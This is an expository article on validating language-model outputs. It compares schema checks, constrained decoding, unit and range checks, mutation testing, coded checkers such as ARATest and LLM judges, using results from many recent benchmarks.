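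The first column shows that validity was a poor test of these answers even when the models could produce invalid outputs. Invalid outputs contained 38% of the wrong answers and 39% of the right ones. On the arithmetic problems, they contained 56% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, so discarding them would have left a smaller share of right answers.

In a second experiment, one of the three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries were valid, with or without enforcement, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with the schema in the prompt to 48.0% with the schema enforced. For one request, a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model got the date, time, person and topic right but booked 180 minutes.

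A duration of 180 minutes passes the schema, which requires a whole number of at least 1. An upper limit of 120 would catch this entry, but it would also reject real half-day workshops and miss a 30-minute meeting entered as 60. Adding an end time to the schema would allow a check that start plus duration equals end. That helps only if the model gets the end time right, and a model that has just written 180 may well write an end time to match.

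Every request in this test gives the meeting length as a number followed by "minute", so a few lines of code could compare that number with the duration field. This check would have caught all 104 wrong entries under the enforced schema, because every one of them had the wrong duration. Real users also ask for "half an hour", which requires a better parser, or "the usual slot", which requires a record of earlier meetings.

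### Ranges and lists of allowed values

A range can also be the wrong kind of rule, because some values within it may not be allowed. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The conference allows only ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The prompt listed them, but the schema declared the rating only as an integer. Five models always gave a permitted rating. The other five gave ratings that weren't permitted 7% to 70% of the time, most often a 4.

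A rating of 4 passes a type check and a range check because it is an integer between 1 and 10, but an enumeration of the six allowed ratings rejects it. If a model picked whole numbers from 1 to 10 at random, the range check would reject none of them and the enumeration would reject four in ten. Neither rule needs a reference answer, and the enumeration takes one line of the schema.

Neither rule shows whether a paper deserves its 6. If a decoder enforces the enumeration, a model that would have written 4 must write something else, perhaps 3 or 5. All the ratings then look valid, and the developer can't see that the model wasn't following the scale. For Llama-3.1-70B, the evidence of this was a 56% failure rate, a good reason to distrust its other ratings too.

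### Extracting data from longer documents

The two benchmarks with the highest failure rates so far used small models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a JSON record, and the main score is the share of values that exactly match the reference answer. GPT-5.4's records matched the schema 99.9% of the time, but 17.5% of their values were wrong, and only 48.6% of the records were right in every field.

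In the paper's results, the sixteen models with more than 97% schema compliance got 17 to 25% of values wrong. The paper's text gives the range for these models as 17 to 31%, but the upper figure belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, whose compliance was 85.8%.

Some of those values are right in substance. Exact matching marks "USA" wrong when the reference answer is "United States", and marks a correct list wrong if its order differs. One of the paper's sample schemas even requires a free-text explanation, and two correct explanations are unlikely to have the same wording. GPT-5.4 scores 88.7% on a softer measure that gives credit for shared words. The reference answers also contain mistakes in about 3% of records, by the benchmark's own estimate. The true error rate is probably well below 17%, though far above the 0.1% of outputs that a validator would reject.

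Validity is also a poor way to choose between models. On meeting transcripts, which are longer and messier, Gemini 2.5 Flash got the most values right (23.7%) but matched the schema only 86.0% of the time, while Nemotron-3-Nano matched it 99.1% of the time and got 15.2% of values right. The company behind the benchmark also ranks its own model in it, though that model doesn't come first on any of the three kinds of source.

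Enforcing a schema changes the kind of error more than the number of correct records. For *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) had GPT-4o write 995 office emails, such as sick notes and requests to borrow equipment, and checked them by hand. Other models then extracted the details. The table totals the results across all models.

| | Schema in prompt | Schema in prompt and enforced |
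|---|---|---|
| Fully correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| No usable record | 1,597 | 18 |

Failures that any program could detect nearly disappeared, while wrong values increased by almost half. Part of the increase must come from previously unusable outputs that now contained several wrong fields each. But the number of fully correct records also fell slightly, for example from 433 to 364 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The emails are synthetic and the models old, so the exact numbers matter less than the shift towards wrong values. Almost every imperfect record that the larger models produced under the enforced schema had at least one wrong value that no schema rule could detect.

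### When enforcement helps and when it fails

Other results favour enforcement. Geng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B three reasoning tasks and compared four constrained decoding engines with free generation. The best engine raised accuracy from 50.7% to 54.0% on one task, from 52.6% to 55.9% on another and from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics. No engine did worse than free generation on any task.

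This seems to contradict Ray's results, but the schemas differed. Geng and colleagues used a schema with a field for reasoning before the answer, so the model could work through the problem first. In a smaller comparison by Ray, with 20 examples per task, a schema with such a field also did better than the answer-only schema (36.5% correct against 26.8%). Letting the model answer freely and converting the result to JSON afterwards did best, at 40.7%. The models differed too. One of Ray's three, SmolLM2, gained from the strict schema because more than half of its outputs were invalid without it. Singh and colleagues tried enforcement on three larger models, and the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

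On large schemas, enforcement can lower even validity. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 35 documents, from three-page CVs to credit agreements of more than 100 pages. The share of valid outputs was 51% with the schema in the prompt and 37% with the providers' own schema modes. All three providers rejected the schema for CVs, although 62% of the CV outputs had been valid without enforcement. No model produced a valid output for the company financial report schema, which has 369 fields, with or without enforcement.

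A rejected schema is at least a visible failure. When the providers accepted a schema, its effect on content was mixed. GPT-5's share of correct fields fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements but rose from 0% to 32.3% on research papers, where GPT-5.2's rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. There were only ten credit agreements and six research papers, so one or two documents can change these figures substantially.

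For tables of sports results in the same benchmark, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues attribute much of this gap to their scoring, which can fail a whole list of athletes over differences in its structure even when most of its values are right. The gap is therefore weaker evidence of how often models misread documents than it first appears.

### Format errors that hide other errors

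When developers don't enforce the schema during generation, they usually validate each output and ask the model to try again if it fails. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) examined 3,997 such attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The schemas used Pydantic, a Python library that can also test relations between fields. In 681 of the 1,126 failed attempts, the model had wrapped its JSON in a code fence, the marks that display text as code in a chat window. A strict parser rejects these outputs before it reads any field.

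Verma removed the fences from the 681 fenced outputs and validated the contents again. Only 48.0% passed. The other 354 broke another rule, nearly always a limit on text length. This finding rests largely on Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 640 of the outputs. Of the 41 from Claude Sonnet 5, only four broke another rule.

The retry messages also left out the hidden errors. When an output was fenced, the model was told only that the JSON didn't parse. Haiku stopped using fences after one or two such messages, but in 24 cases it used up all its attempts, and each time the final output had a text that exceeded the same length limit as in the first attempt. Verma suggests removing the fence before validating so that the message includes the real problem, but didn't test whether this would help.

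Hidden errors can make a better prompt look worse. A new prompt with examples cut Haiku's fenced outputs from 49.0% to 25.0% of attempts, but length errors appeared to rise from 14.4% to 22.7% because fences hid fewer of them. Including those inside fences, length errors were about as common under both prompts (37.8% with the old one and 36.9% with the new one).

Many of these failures are weak evidence about content, which Verma didn't score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 18 times because a text exceeded its length limit, often by a few words, and all 18 outputs passed under more generous limits. In another case, a model returned "888_7th_avenue" as the identifier for an entity named after a street address. The identifier was faithful to the name, but the schema required identifiers to start with a letter. Such violations prove only that an output breaks the format. They belong in a separate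 count from wrong values, because otherwise the violation rate is no longer a lower bound on content errors.

Early failures can also hide problems that later checks would catch. Verma wrote four rules that link fields, such as one that compares a stated number of facts with the length of the list. No output that reached these rules broke them, but outputs that failed the JSON check were never tested against them.

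## Experiments on wrong units, wrong scale and impossible values

A schema can require the unit field to contain "mmol/L", but it can't check whether a concentration belongs in a particular formula or establish that 0.5 mol/L and 500 mmol/L are the same concentration. Dimensional analysis does both without a reference answer.

### How a program checks units

Habera and Zilian (2026), in *Automated Dimensional Analysis for PDEs*, set out the method in a form that software can apply. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, and a unit is a scale for measuring it, such as the metre or the foot. The international system of units has seven base dimensions: amount of substance, electric current, length, luminous intensity, mass, temperature and time. A program stores each quantity's dimension as a vector of seven exponents. Mechanics needs only three of them:

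| Quantity | Unit | Length | Mass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | m/s | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Acceleration | m/s² | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Force | newton | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Energy | joule | 2 | 1 | −2 |

When a formula multiplies two quantities, the program adds their vectors, and when it divides them, the program subtracts. Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its vector by that power. A formula may add or compare two quantities only if their vectors are equal. A pure number has a vector of zeros.

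Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024), in *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, describe a tool that applies these rules to scientific programs. One of their examples calculates the height of a thrown object:

x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀

If we write dimensions as exponents of length and time only, a is (1, −2) and t² is (0, 2), so the first term is (1, 0), a length. The second term is (1, −1) + (0, 1), which is also (1, 0), and x₀ is a length too, so the formula passes. If a model writes at instead of at², the first term becomes (1, −1), a velocity. A velocity can't be added to a length, so the formula is wrong whatever numbers go into it.

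If the model instead leaves out the ½ or flips a minus sign, the formula still passes the unit check, because neither mistake changes the units. The example program uses an acceleration of −9.8 m/s², a starting speed of 20 m/s and a starting height of zero. After two seconds the object is 20.4 m up, but the formula without the ½ gives 0.8 m. Both are possible heights, so a range check wouldn't catch the error either.

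Danish and colleagues cite a theorem by the computer scientist Andrew Kennedy that explains this gap. If a function takes one quantity n, works in any unit and returns a result in the square of that unit, it must have the form k × n² for some number k. The unit check therefore determines the exponent but not k.

Two values with equal dimension vectors can still be in different units, so a program must convert both to a canonical unit, one agreed unit for each kind of quantity, before comparing them. For example, 500 mmol/L converts to 0.5 mol/L, so the two are equal, while 5.4 and 54 mmol/L still differ by a factor of ten after conversion. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because ground software produced figures in pound-force seconds and the navigation system expected newton-seconds. Both units measure force multiplied by time, so a dimension check alone would have accepted the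 figures. Conversion would have exposed the mismatch, a factor of about 4.4, but only if the figures had been labeled with their unit.

### Where dimensional analysis goes wrong

A missing dimensionless factor can matter even when its effect is small. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested twelve language models on calculations from radiotherapy and related fields. Some of the calculations need a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient, ((100 + d) ÷ 100)², where d is a depth in centimetres. At a depth of 1.5 cm the factor is 1.03, so omitting it puts the answer out by about 3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted it in 19 of 20 calculations. The answer still has the right unit, and no sensible range is narrow enough to exclude a 3% error.

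Different quantities can also have the same vector. Torque is force times length, or (1, 1, −2) + (1, 0, 0) = (2, 1, −2), which is also the vector for energy. In radiation medicine, the gray measures the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, and the sievert weights that energy by the harm it does. Both are joules per kilogram, but for alpha particles the two values differ by a factor of twenty. Nusrat's grading program converts units with Pint, a Python library, and has a separate rule that distinguishes gray from sievert.

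Temperature scales with different zero points cause another problem. A reading of 10 °C is 283.15 K, but a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 10 K, so the correct conversion depends on whether the value is a reading or a change. The gas laws need temperatures in kelvin. If a model uses 25 instead of 298.15 for a room at 25 °C, the calculated pressure is about twelve times too low, even though the formula's dimensions are consistent. Conversion can also hide a scale error. If a model copies 95 °C as 9.5 °C, the tenfold error becomes a factor of only 1.3 in kelvin (368.15 K and 282.65 K).

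A strict dimension check also rejects some correct outputs. The laboratory's glucose of 5.4 mmol/L is an amount of substance per volume and the equivalent 97 mg/dL is a mass per volume, so their dimension vectors differ. The conversion factor of 18 is specific to glucose. The osmolality formula also fails the check, because it adds three values in mmol/L and reports the sum in mOsm/kg. The formula works because a litre of blood plasma contains roughly a kilogram of water. The hospital would have to list the glucose conversion and the osmolality formula as exceptions.

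Someone must also assign the vectors. A program can look up the vector for "mmol/L", but the vector for a symbol in a formula depends on what the symbol represents. *AI Buckingham* (2026) uses language models to assign the vectors and revise them after a check. Revision raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, which often produced wrong exponents, but by only 2.0 points for the newer GPT-5 mini. In one test case, every initial assignment was correct, but six trials still failed because of the checker's own corrections and the records it cited.

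### Units in running text

The examples so far have a number and a unit in known places. Summaries of scientific papers don't. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, built a benchmark of 1,500 summaries from 741 sentences in biomedical, materials-science and computer-science papers. Each summary belongs to one of five classes:

- correct, which includes the same quantity in a different unit
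- unit error, where the dimension has changed (12 nM becomes 12 mg/mL)
- scale error (92% becomes 9.2%)
- relation error, such as "lower" for "higher", or 48 hours for 24
- unsupported, where the summary adds a claim such as "the highest ever reported".

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, then it and GPT-5.4 mini labelled them independently. The two models agreed on 1,360 summaries, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided the labels for the other 140. A human who labelled 50 of the summaries agreed with the final label on 47.

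Zhang's UnitGraph Verifier is a rule-based checker that uses no language model. It first looks for phrases that signal an unsupported claim. It then uses the quantulum library to find numbers and units in the summary and the source, and pairs each quantity in the summary with one in the source, using Pint to convert units. If the paired quantities have different dimensions, it counts a unit error, and if they differ tenfold, it counts a scale error. Finally, it looks for reversed comparisons and values attached to the wrong thing.

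Scores are F1 values, which combine the share of a class's cases that a system finds with the share of its verdicts for that class that are correct. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the five classes.

| System | Macro-F1 | Unit errors | Scale errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (best off-the-shelf fact-checker) | 0.295 | 0.337 | 0.000 |
| quantulum and Pint only | 0.385 | 0.548 | 0.708 |
| UnitGraph Verifier | 0.537 | 0.620 | 0.612 |
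| Fine-tuned encoder | 0.899 | 0.923 | 0.896 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.951 | 0.975 | 0.958 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.967 |

Zhang's results don't show whether the six off-the-shelf fact-checkers can detect a wrong magnitude. All six scored 0.000 on scale errors, and Zhang concludes that none of them can. But the fact-checkers only output whether the source supports a summary, so Zhang had to translate each "no" into one of the error classes. The translation rule could yield "unsupported", "relation error" or "unit error", but never "scale error", so even a fact-checker that rejected every summary with a scale error would have scored zero.

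Claude Opus 4.7's score is also slightly inflated, because the model had assigned the final labels in disputed cases. GPT-5.5 scored almost as high without having assigned any of those labels.

The rules do worse mainly because they have to find and pair the quantities first. Suppose the source has "yield rose from 40% to 92% at 95 °C" and the summary has "at 95 °C the yield was 92%". The simpler checker in the table pairs quantities by position, so it compares 40% with 95 °C and reports a unit error in a correct summary. The UnitGraph Verifier pairs them by what they describe, which requires understanding the sentence. Its list of suspicious phrases also causes it to mark a faithful summary as unsupported if the summary uses "due to" where the source has "because of".

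The UnitGraph Verifier accepted only 48.1% of the correct summaries that Zhang rewrote in equivalent units. This is the best evidence that arithmetic isn't the problem, since converting 95 °C to 368.15 K is trivial for Pint. Longer texts would presumably be harder, because Zhang used only source sentences with at most three quantities. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) also found weaknesses in rule-based extraction, which worked least well for claims about formation energy. A rival method that compares repeated answers from the same model was strongest on those claims.

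This has little effect on the hospital's database, because its records store the test, the value and the unit in separate fields. A rule can therefore start with the arithmetic.

### An encoder that couldn't convert units

The fine-tuned encoder is a fairly small model (400 million parameters) that reads a source sentence and a summary and assigns a class. Zhang trained it on 1,200 labelled examples at a time and tested it on the remaining 300. It did far better than the rules overall but worse on correct summaries with converted quantities. It accepted only 66 of these 181 summaries, a false alarm rate of 63.5%. It classified 99 of the others as scale errors, presumably because conversion had changed the numbers, as when 95 °C becomes 368.15 K.

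Zhang fixed this by using the conversion rules to change the units in correct summaries, then adding the results to the training set as further correct examples, about 155 each time. Accuracy on the rewrites rose to 98.2%, and macro-F1 rose slightly, from 0.899 to 0.902. DeepSeek V4-Flash, a much larger model, reached 83.4% accuracy on the same rewrites.

The 98.2% may overstate how well the encoder converts units. The same code produced the training examples and the test, so the encoder met only the kinds of conversion it had practised. All the rewrites in the test were also correct, so an encoder that had learned to accept any change of unit would do just as well as one that had learned to convert. The test would need wrong conversions, such as 95 °C rewritten as 386.15 K, to tell the two apart. On a different benchmark of 206 scientific claims, the repaired encoder judged seven more claims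 correctly than the original, too few to rule out chance.

Zhang compared five ways of joining the rules and the encoder:

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0.899 |
| Combine both verdicts, with a weight of 25% on the rules | 0.895 |
| Use the joint verdict if they agree, otherwise the encoder's | 0.888 as printed |
| Give the encoder the rules' findings as extra input | 0.879 |
| Train the encoder on labels from the rules, 1,200 examples | 0.622 |
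| The same with 3,298 examples | 0.518 |
| Train the encoder on correct summaries with converted units | 0.902 |

The joint method's reported score of 0.888 must be a mistake. The method uses the encoder's verdict whether or not the rules agree with it, so the rules can never change a verdict, as Zhang notes in the appendix. The joint score therefore has to equal the encoder's, 0.899.

Labels from the rules hurt the encoder most because they matched the true label only 53.1% of the time, and adding more of them made it worse. Conversion worked because it uses the rules only to turn a known quantity into another unit, which they do exactly, and not to read sentences, where they are less reliable. Zhang didn't try a narrower combination, in which the rules could overturn only the encoder's "scale error" verdicts, and only when the two quantities convert to the same value.

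### Answers wrong by exactly ten, a hundred or a thousand

In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) tested five open models on producing quantities rather than checking them. The models were given 3,600 short word problems in several equivalent forms, for example with 330 centimetres in place of 3.3 metres. The question always asked for the answer in the original unit.

Four of the models correctly answered at least 97% of the problems with converted units. The fifth, Mistral Small 4, fell from 98.0% to 69.9%. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. One problem was to find the total length, in metres, of 11 boards that are each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but gave its final answer as 3,630 metres. Any schema that requires a number and a unit of length accepts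 this answer, and so does a dimension check.

A range check can catch such errors if the range is narrow enough. If the true values are spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, the formula derived earlier gives these results for Mistral's 265 errors:

| Range | Factor of 10 (96) | Factor of 100 (70) | Factor of 1,000 (99) | All 265 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 96 | 70 | 99 | 100% |
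| 1 to 100 | 48 | 70 | 99 | 82% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 32 | 47 | 99 | 67% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 24 | 35 | 74 | 50% |

A range of 1 to 100 metres for a carpenter's boards would therefore reject the 3,630. A general rule for lengths that also had to allow road distances might span six or more factors of ten and catch few of these errors. Each field needs its own limits, as each laboratory test does.

The board example also contradicts itself, because the working and the final answer give the same number with different units. Code can check for this only if the model shows its working. Three quarters of Mistral's answers to these problems were at most 13 tokens long, which leaves little room for any working.

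Another option is to ask the same question in different forms, with the logical constraint that all the answers must agree. Mistral got at least one version wrong in 15.2% of the 3,600 problems, but it gave the same wrong answer to every version in only 0.3%. Checking for disagreement or answers the parser couldn't read caught nearly all the problems with an error. But this check can raise many false alarms. In a follow-up on 120 problems, the five models each answered three versions of every problem, and the final answer was chosen by majority vote. The answers disagreed in 122 cases, and the final answer was still right in 121 of them.

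A parser can reject correct answers because of how the numbers are written. Atta-Duncan's original parser accepted 1.494e4 but not 1.494 × 10⁴, although the prompt hadn't ruled out either format. It rejected 991 correct answers from Mistral out of 1,000 problems in scientific notation. A check that runs after such a parser would have almost no values to test.

Mistral ran without its reasoning mode in this study, so stronger models may rarely make this mistake, but they still make some scale errors. The four best models in Nusrat's benchmark got at least 99.3% of the calculations right, and three of their five genuine errors were misplaced decimal points in a radiation dose.

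### A change of units halfway through a calculation

Unit errors can also occur between steps. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. In one version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rewritten a step in a different unit, for example changing a total jogging time of 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds.

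Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2%. Ministral 3B lost 33 percentage points and GPT-4o mini 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2 and Mistral Large 1. With 100 problems per model, only the two largest drops were statistically significant. Planting a wrong sum instead of a new unit caused a larger average loss of 18 points.

The paper calls the altered steps unit conversion errors, but 14,400 seconds does equal 240 minutes, so a program that converts units would find nothing wrong with the step. The error appears in the final answer. On a question about how many minutes it takes to wash 64 windows, GPT-4o mini carried 9,600 seconds over from the altered step and answered 9600 instead of 160. Answers in the benchmark are numbers without units, so this one is wrong by a factor of 60. If the output had a unit field, code could convert the answer to 160 minutes or reject it for having the wrong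 unit.

Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution, because many of the questions don't specify a unit. For "How long will it take?", an answer in seconds is unusual but correct. Models also sometimes reject correct steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one of the altered problems, but in its working it labelled "10800 seconds" incorrect for a period of three hours, which is exactly 10,800 seconds.

### Values that cannot occur

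*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models detect an impossible value that is already in the source text. The researchers took medical exam questions that a model had answered correctly and used GPT-4o to replace one number in each with an impossible one, such as a body temperature of 48 °C. They also added an answer option saying that the text contains false or impossible information, and told the model to choose only that option if it applied. Two physicians reviewed 100 of the altered questions and judged 97% valid.

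In one question, the patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, was changed from 4.2 to 420 mg/dL, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the new option. DeepSeek-V3 made the same mistake when a platelet count was changed from 45,000 to 4,500,000 per cubic millimetre. Pan and colleagues describe impossible values as highly effective at causing failures. Reversing the question was the most effective of their six kinds of alteration and made models fail 60% of the time on average, so the average for impossible values was at most 60%.

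The test is generous because the instructions tell the model that a value might be impossible, and a user who pastes in a laboratory report gives no such warning. The scoring is strict, however. A model that recognises 420 as a slip for 4.2 and gives the right diagnosis still fails if it doesn't report the problem. None of the models is newer than June 2025.

Ordinary range checks can catch these errors. The creatinine and platelet values are both wrong by a factor of 100, and a fixed upper limit for creatinine, such as 100 mg/dL, rejects the first without any medical reasoning. The error in body temperature is much smaller, but a range check still works because people survive only within a narrow range of temperatures. The hospital should run these checks on the report itself as well as on the model's output. If the model changes 420 to 4.2 while copying and doesn't flag the change, the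 new record passes every range check, and only a comparison with the source text reveals the error.

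## Planted errors: coded checks and LLM judges on the same evidence

Pan and colleagues knew that a creatinine of 420 mg/dL was wrong because they had planted it. Planting errors also lets researchers run coded checks and LLM judges on the same outputs and count the errors each one catches.

### How the method works

Software testers call this mutation testing. A mutant is a copy of a program with one fault inserted on purpose, and a mutation operator is the rule that inserts it. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants that a set of tests detects, leaving out equivalent mutants, which behave just like the original:

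mutation score = mutants detected ÷ (mutants created − equivalent mutants)

The hospital could do the same with a correct laboratory record. One mutation operator could move the decimal point in a glucose of 5.4 mmol/L, and another could swap its digits. The range check catches only the first mutant, so its detection rate depends on how often the tester uses each operator. Swapping the digits of 5.5 would change nothing, so counting that result as a missed fault would understate the check's detection rate.

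A fair test also needs correct outputs, to measure false alarms. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults, including tenfold doses and swapped units, in records of AI agents working with de-identified patient files. The study also includes 60 harmless edits, such as adding a zero to the end of a decimal number. A judge that flags these is reacting to the edit, not to an error. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. The study can't measure the same rate for its rule-based checker, because a run had to pass that checker to count as correct.

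Software researchers disagree about how well planted faults represent real ones. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), earlier work found that carefully selected mutants are a good guide, while faults planted by hand can make tests look worse than they are. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites later work by Papadakis and colleagues, who found that the mutation score was only weakly related to real fault detection once they controlled for the number of tests. Larger sets of tests catch more mutants and more real faults, which can make the two measures seem more closely related than they are.

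The result also depends on whether the defects were designed with the checks in mind. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), coded checks caught all 27 planted defects, and a language model asked to list every problem caught 11. But each defect was meant for one particular check to catch. According to the paper, the coded checks' score measures whether they trigger, not how many defects they would catch in ordinary manuscripts.

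Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, present 27 rules for testing software that translates requests from one AI provider's format into another's. A translator may drop the marker showing that a tool has failed and still produce a request that matches the new schema. The rules caught 95 of 125 held-out planted faults based on the specifications (76%) and flagged 2 of 100 permitted changes. When the researchers ran the rules on real translators, human reviewers confirmed 31 of 54 suspected defects in requests.

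### Turning a claim into a test

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces ARATest, a library that tests research papers' claims against the papers' own tables. Because the claims are written as sentences, someone must first turn each one into a declaration that code can apply, which specifies which cases count, which quantities to compare and what relation must hold between them.

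One paper claims that a measure called LCA distance predicts an image classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar data better than the classifier's ordinary accuracy score does. The declaration lists four datasets and requires the correlation for LCA distance to be higher than the correlation for ordinary accuracy on each. It contains none of the reported numbers, which ARATest reads from the table. LCA distance has the higher correlation on all four datasets, for example 0.956 against 0.522 on ObjectNet. It has the lower correlation on a fifth, ImageNet-v2, at 0.582 against 0.980, but the claim excludes that dataset, so a rule that covered every row of the table would have raised a false alarm.

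The declaration must also specify what counts as one case, such as a single run or an average over several runs. ARATest can test claims on new experiments as well as on published tables. For one such claim, the researchers required the average result over several random seeds to lie between 0.13 and 0.23. One of three runs gave 0.235, but the average was 0.2075, so the claim held. A rule applied to each run separately would have reported a violation.

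A language model may write and review the declarations, but only ordinary code computes the verdicts, so the same declaration and table always give the same result.

### Three verdicts and rounded numbers

ARATest marks each comparison as true, false or impossible to decide from the printed figures. For a claim about every case, it then gives one of three verdicts:

- violated, if at least one comparison is false
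- inconclusive, if none is false but at least one is undecided
- holds, if all are true.

Further cases can change a result from "holds" to "violated", but never the reverse. A claim about a minimum number of cases is violated only if the total would fall short even with every undecided comparison counted as a pass.

Most undecided comparisons are due to rounding. If a table gives one score as 84.8 and another as 84.77, the first could be anything from 84.75 to 84.85, so either score could be higher. ARATest leaves a comparison undecided if the difference is smaller than half a unit in the last printed digit of the less precise number. In this example the difference is 0.03 and the threshold is 0.05, so the comparison is undecided.

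Claims about ratios and differences need interval arithmetic, which carries the range of each rounded number through the calculation. One paper states that its method trains a model 8.4 times faster than a rival. Its table gives the rival's time as 5,128.3 and its own as 592.1. Each number could be off by 0.05, so the true ratio lies between these two values:

lowest: 5,128.25 ÷ 592.15 = 8.660

highest: 5,128.35 ÷ 592.05 = 8.662

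A stated value of 8.4 could have been rounded from anything between 8.35 and 8.45. The two ranges don't overlap, so rounding cannot explain the difference and the claim fails the check. The paper's authors confirmed the error. The 8.4 matches a less precise table in the first version of their paper, so they presumably updated the table but not the sentence. Readers could easily miss the error because the correct ratio, 8.66, doesn't appear in the table.

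Another claim was a gain of 21.8 points, from 57.3 to 79.1. The printed numbers differ by exactly 21.8, but because they are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from 21.7 to 21.9. A stated gain of 21.8 covers only 21.75 to 21.85, so the verdict is inconclusive. A checker with only two verdicts would have to pass or fail such claims without enough evidence for either.

### 553 planted faults

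To compare the checker with LLM judges, He and colleagues altered result tables from two machine-learning papers. They swapped the scores of a method and a competing method, or changed one score by just enough, or more than enough, to reverse a comparison. They kept an altered table only if the change made a true comparison in the claim false, which left 553 faults. The checker and the judges received the same rules and numbers. Both judges were gpt-6-luna, and one could use a calculator. The checker or a judge counted as finding a fault only if it cited a comparison that the fault affected.

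| | Coded checker | Direct judge | Judge with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the planted fault | 553 | 342 | 319 |
| Refuted the claim by another comparison | 0 | 127 | 75 |
| Did neither | 0 | 84 | 159 |
| False alarms on 19 correct controls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average time per check | 1.7 s | 15.1 s | 16.8 s |

The direct judge missed 211 planted faults, but in 127 of these cases it correctly rejected the claim for a different reason. For 265 of the 553 faults, the table already contradicted the claim before it was altered. In one case, the planted fault concerned 29.8 and 30.8, but the judge cited 10.9 and 11.0. The direct judge recognized that the claim was false in 469 of 553 cases (85%) and the judge with a calculator did so in 394 (71%), but someone correcting the table would also need to know about the errors they missed.

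Some of the remaining misses were plain mistakes. In one, the direct judge passed a required comparison even though the scores, 84.75 and 84.77, were in the wrong order. The judges were also inconsistent. Over five attempts, the direct judge gave the same verdict every time on 396 of 504 sets of evidence, and the judge with a calculator did so on only 259.

The judge with the calculator performed poorly, but this is little evidence about whether arithmetic tools help. It used the calculator on only 44 of the 504 sets, and 37 of those attempts ended because the conversation exceeded its length limit. On the sets that both judges completed, the judge with the calculator found slightly more faults (318 against 307).

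The checker caught all 553 planted faults, but the test included only faults that broke the declared rule, which is the same rule the checker tests. If someone mistypes a winning score of 90.1 as 89.1 and the rival has 85.0, the claim about the winner still holds, so the checker would miss the error and the test would have excluded it. The perfect score shows that the code applies its rules correctly, but it doesn't measure what share of errors in tables the rules would catch. The program that labelled the faults also read the tables with the checker's own parser, so a parsing mistake could have affected both.

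The judges' results come from one model working on altered copies of two papers. The absence of false alarms in the 19 controls is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a method that flags 15% of correct outputs would still flag none of the 19 about one time in twenty.

Coded rules performed worse than language models in Zhang's benchmark, where the rules had to find the quantities in running text. ARATest instead reads numbers from labelled cells already specified in the declaration.

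### A looser tolerance and a swapped header

Developers often widen a tolerance to avoid false alarms. He et al. tried six tolerances on 24 of the altered tables. Eighteen had a score changed by 0.01, the smallest printed unit, and the other six had swapped scores. The checker found all 24 faults at tolerances up to 0.005. At 0.01 it missed 12, because computers store decimals only approximately and some differences of 0.01 came out slightly smaller. At 0.02 and above it found only the six swaps. The unaltered tables raised no false alarms at any tolerance, so widening it had no benefit in this test.

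ARATest also found an error that nobody had planted. An unaltered table from one of the two papers appeared to contradict the paper's claim because an AI tool had swapped two column headers, average accuracy and final accuracy, when converting the paper into structured data. The converted table passed schema validation, presumably because both columns hold the same kind of number. All 42 comparisons held once the headers were corrected.

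He and colleagues had an AI agent write declarations for 243 claims from 33 converted papers and projects. Only 54 claims got a declaration that an AI reviewer accepted as faithful and that matched usable evidence. ARATest decided 40 of those, or 16% of all the claims. Of these, 32 held and 8 were violated. Four of the violations came from the papers or their data and four from the conversion. Of the 189 claims without a usable test, 123 needed a different method, as theorems do. The researchers designed their rules with these claims in view, so the share of claims decided could be lower for other papers.

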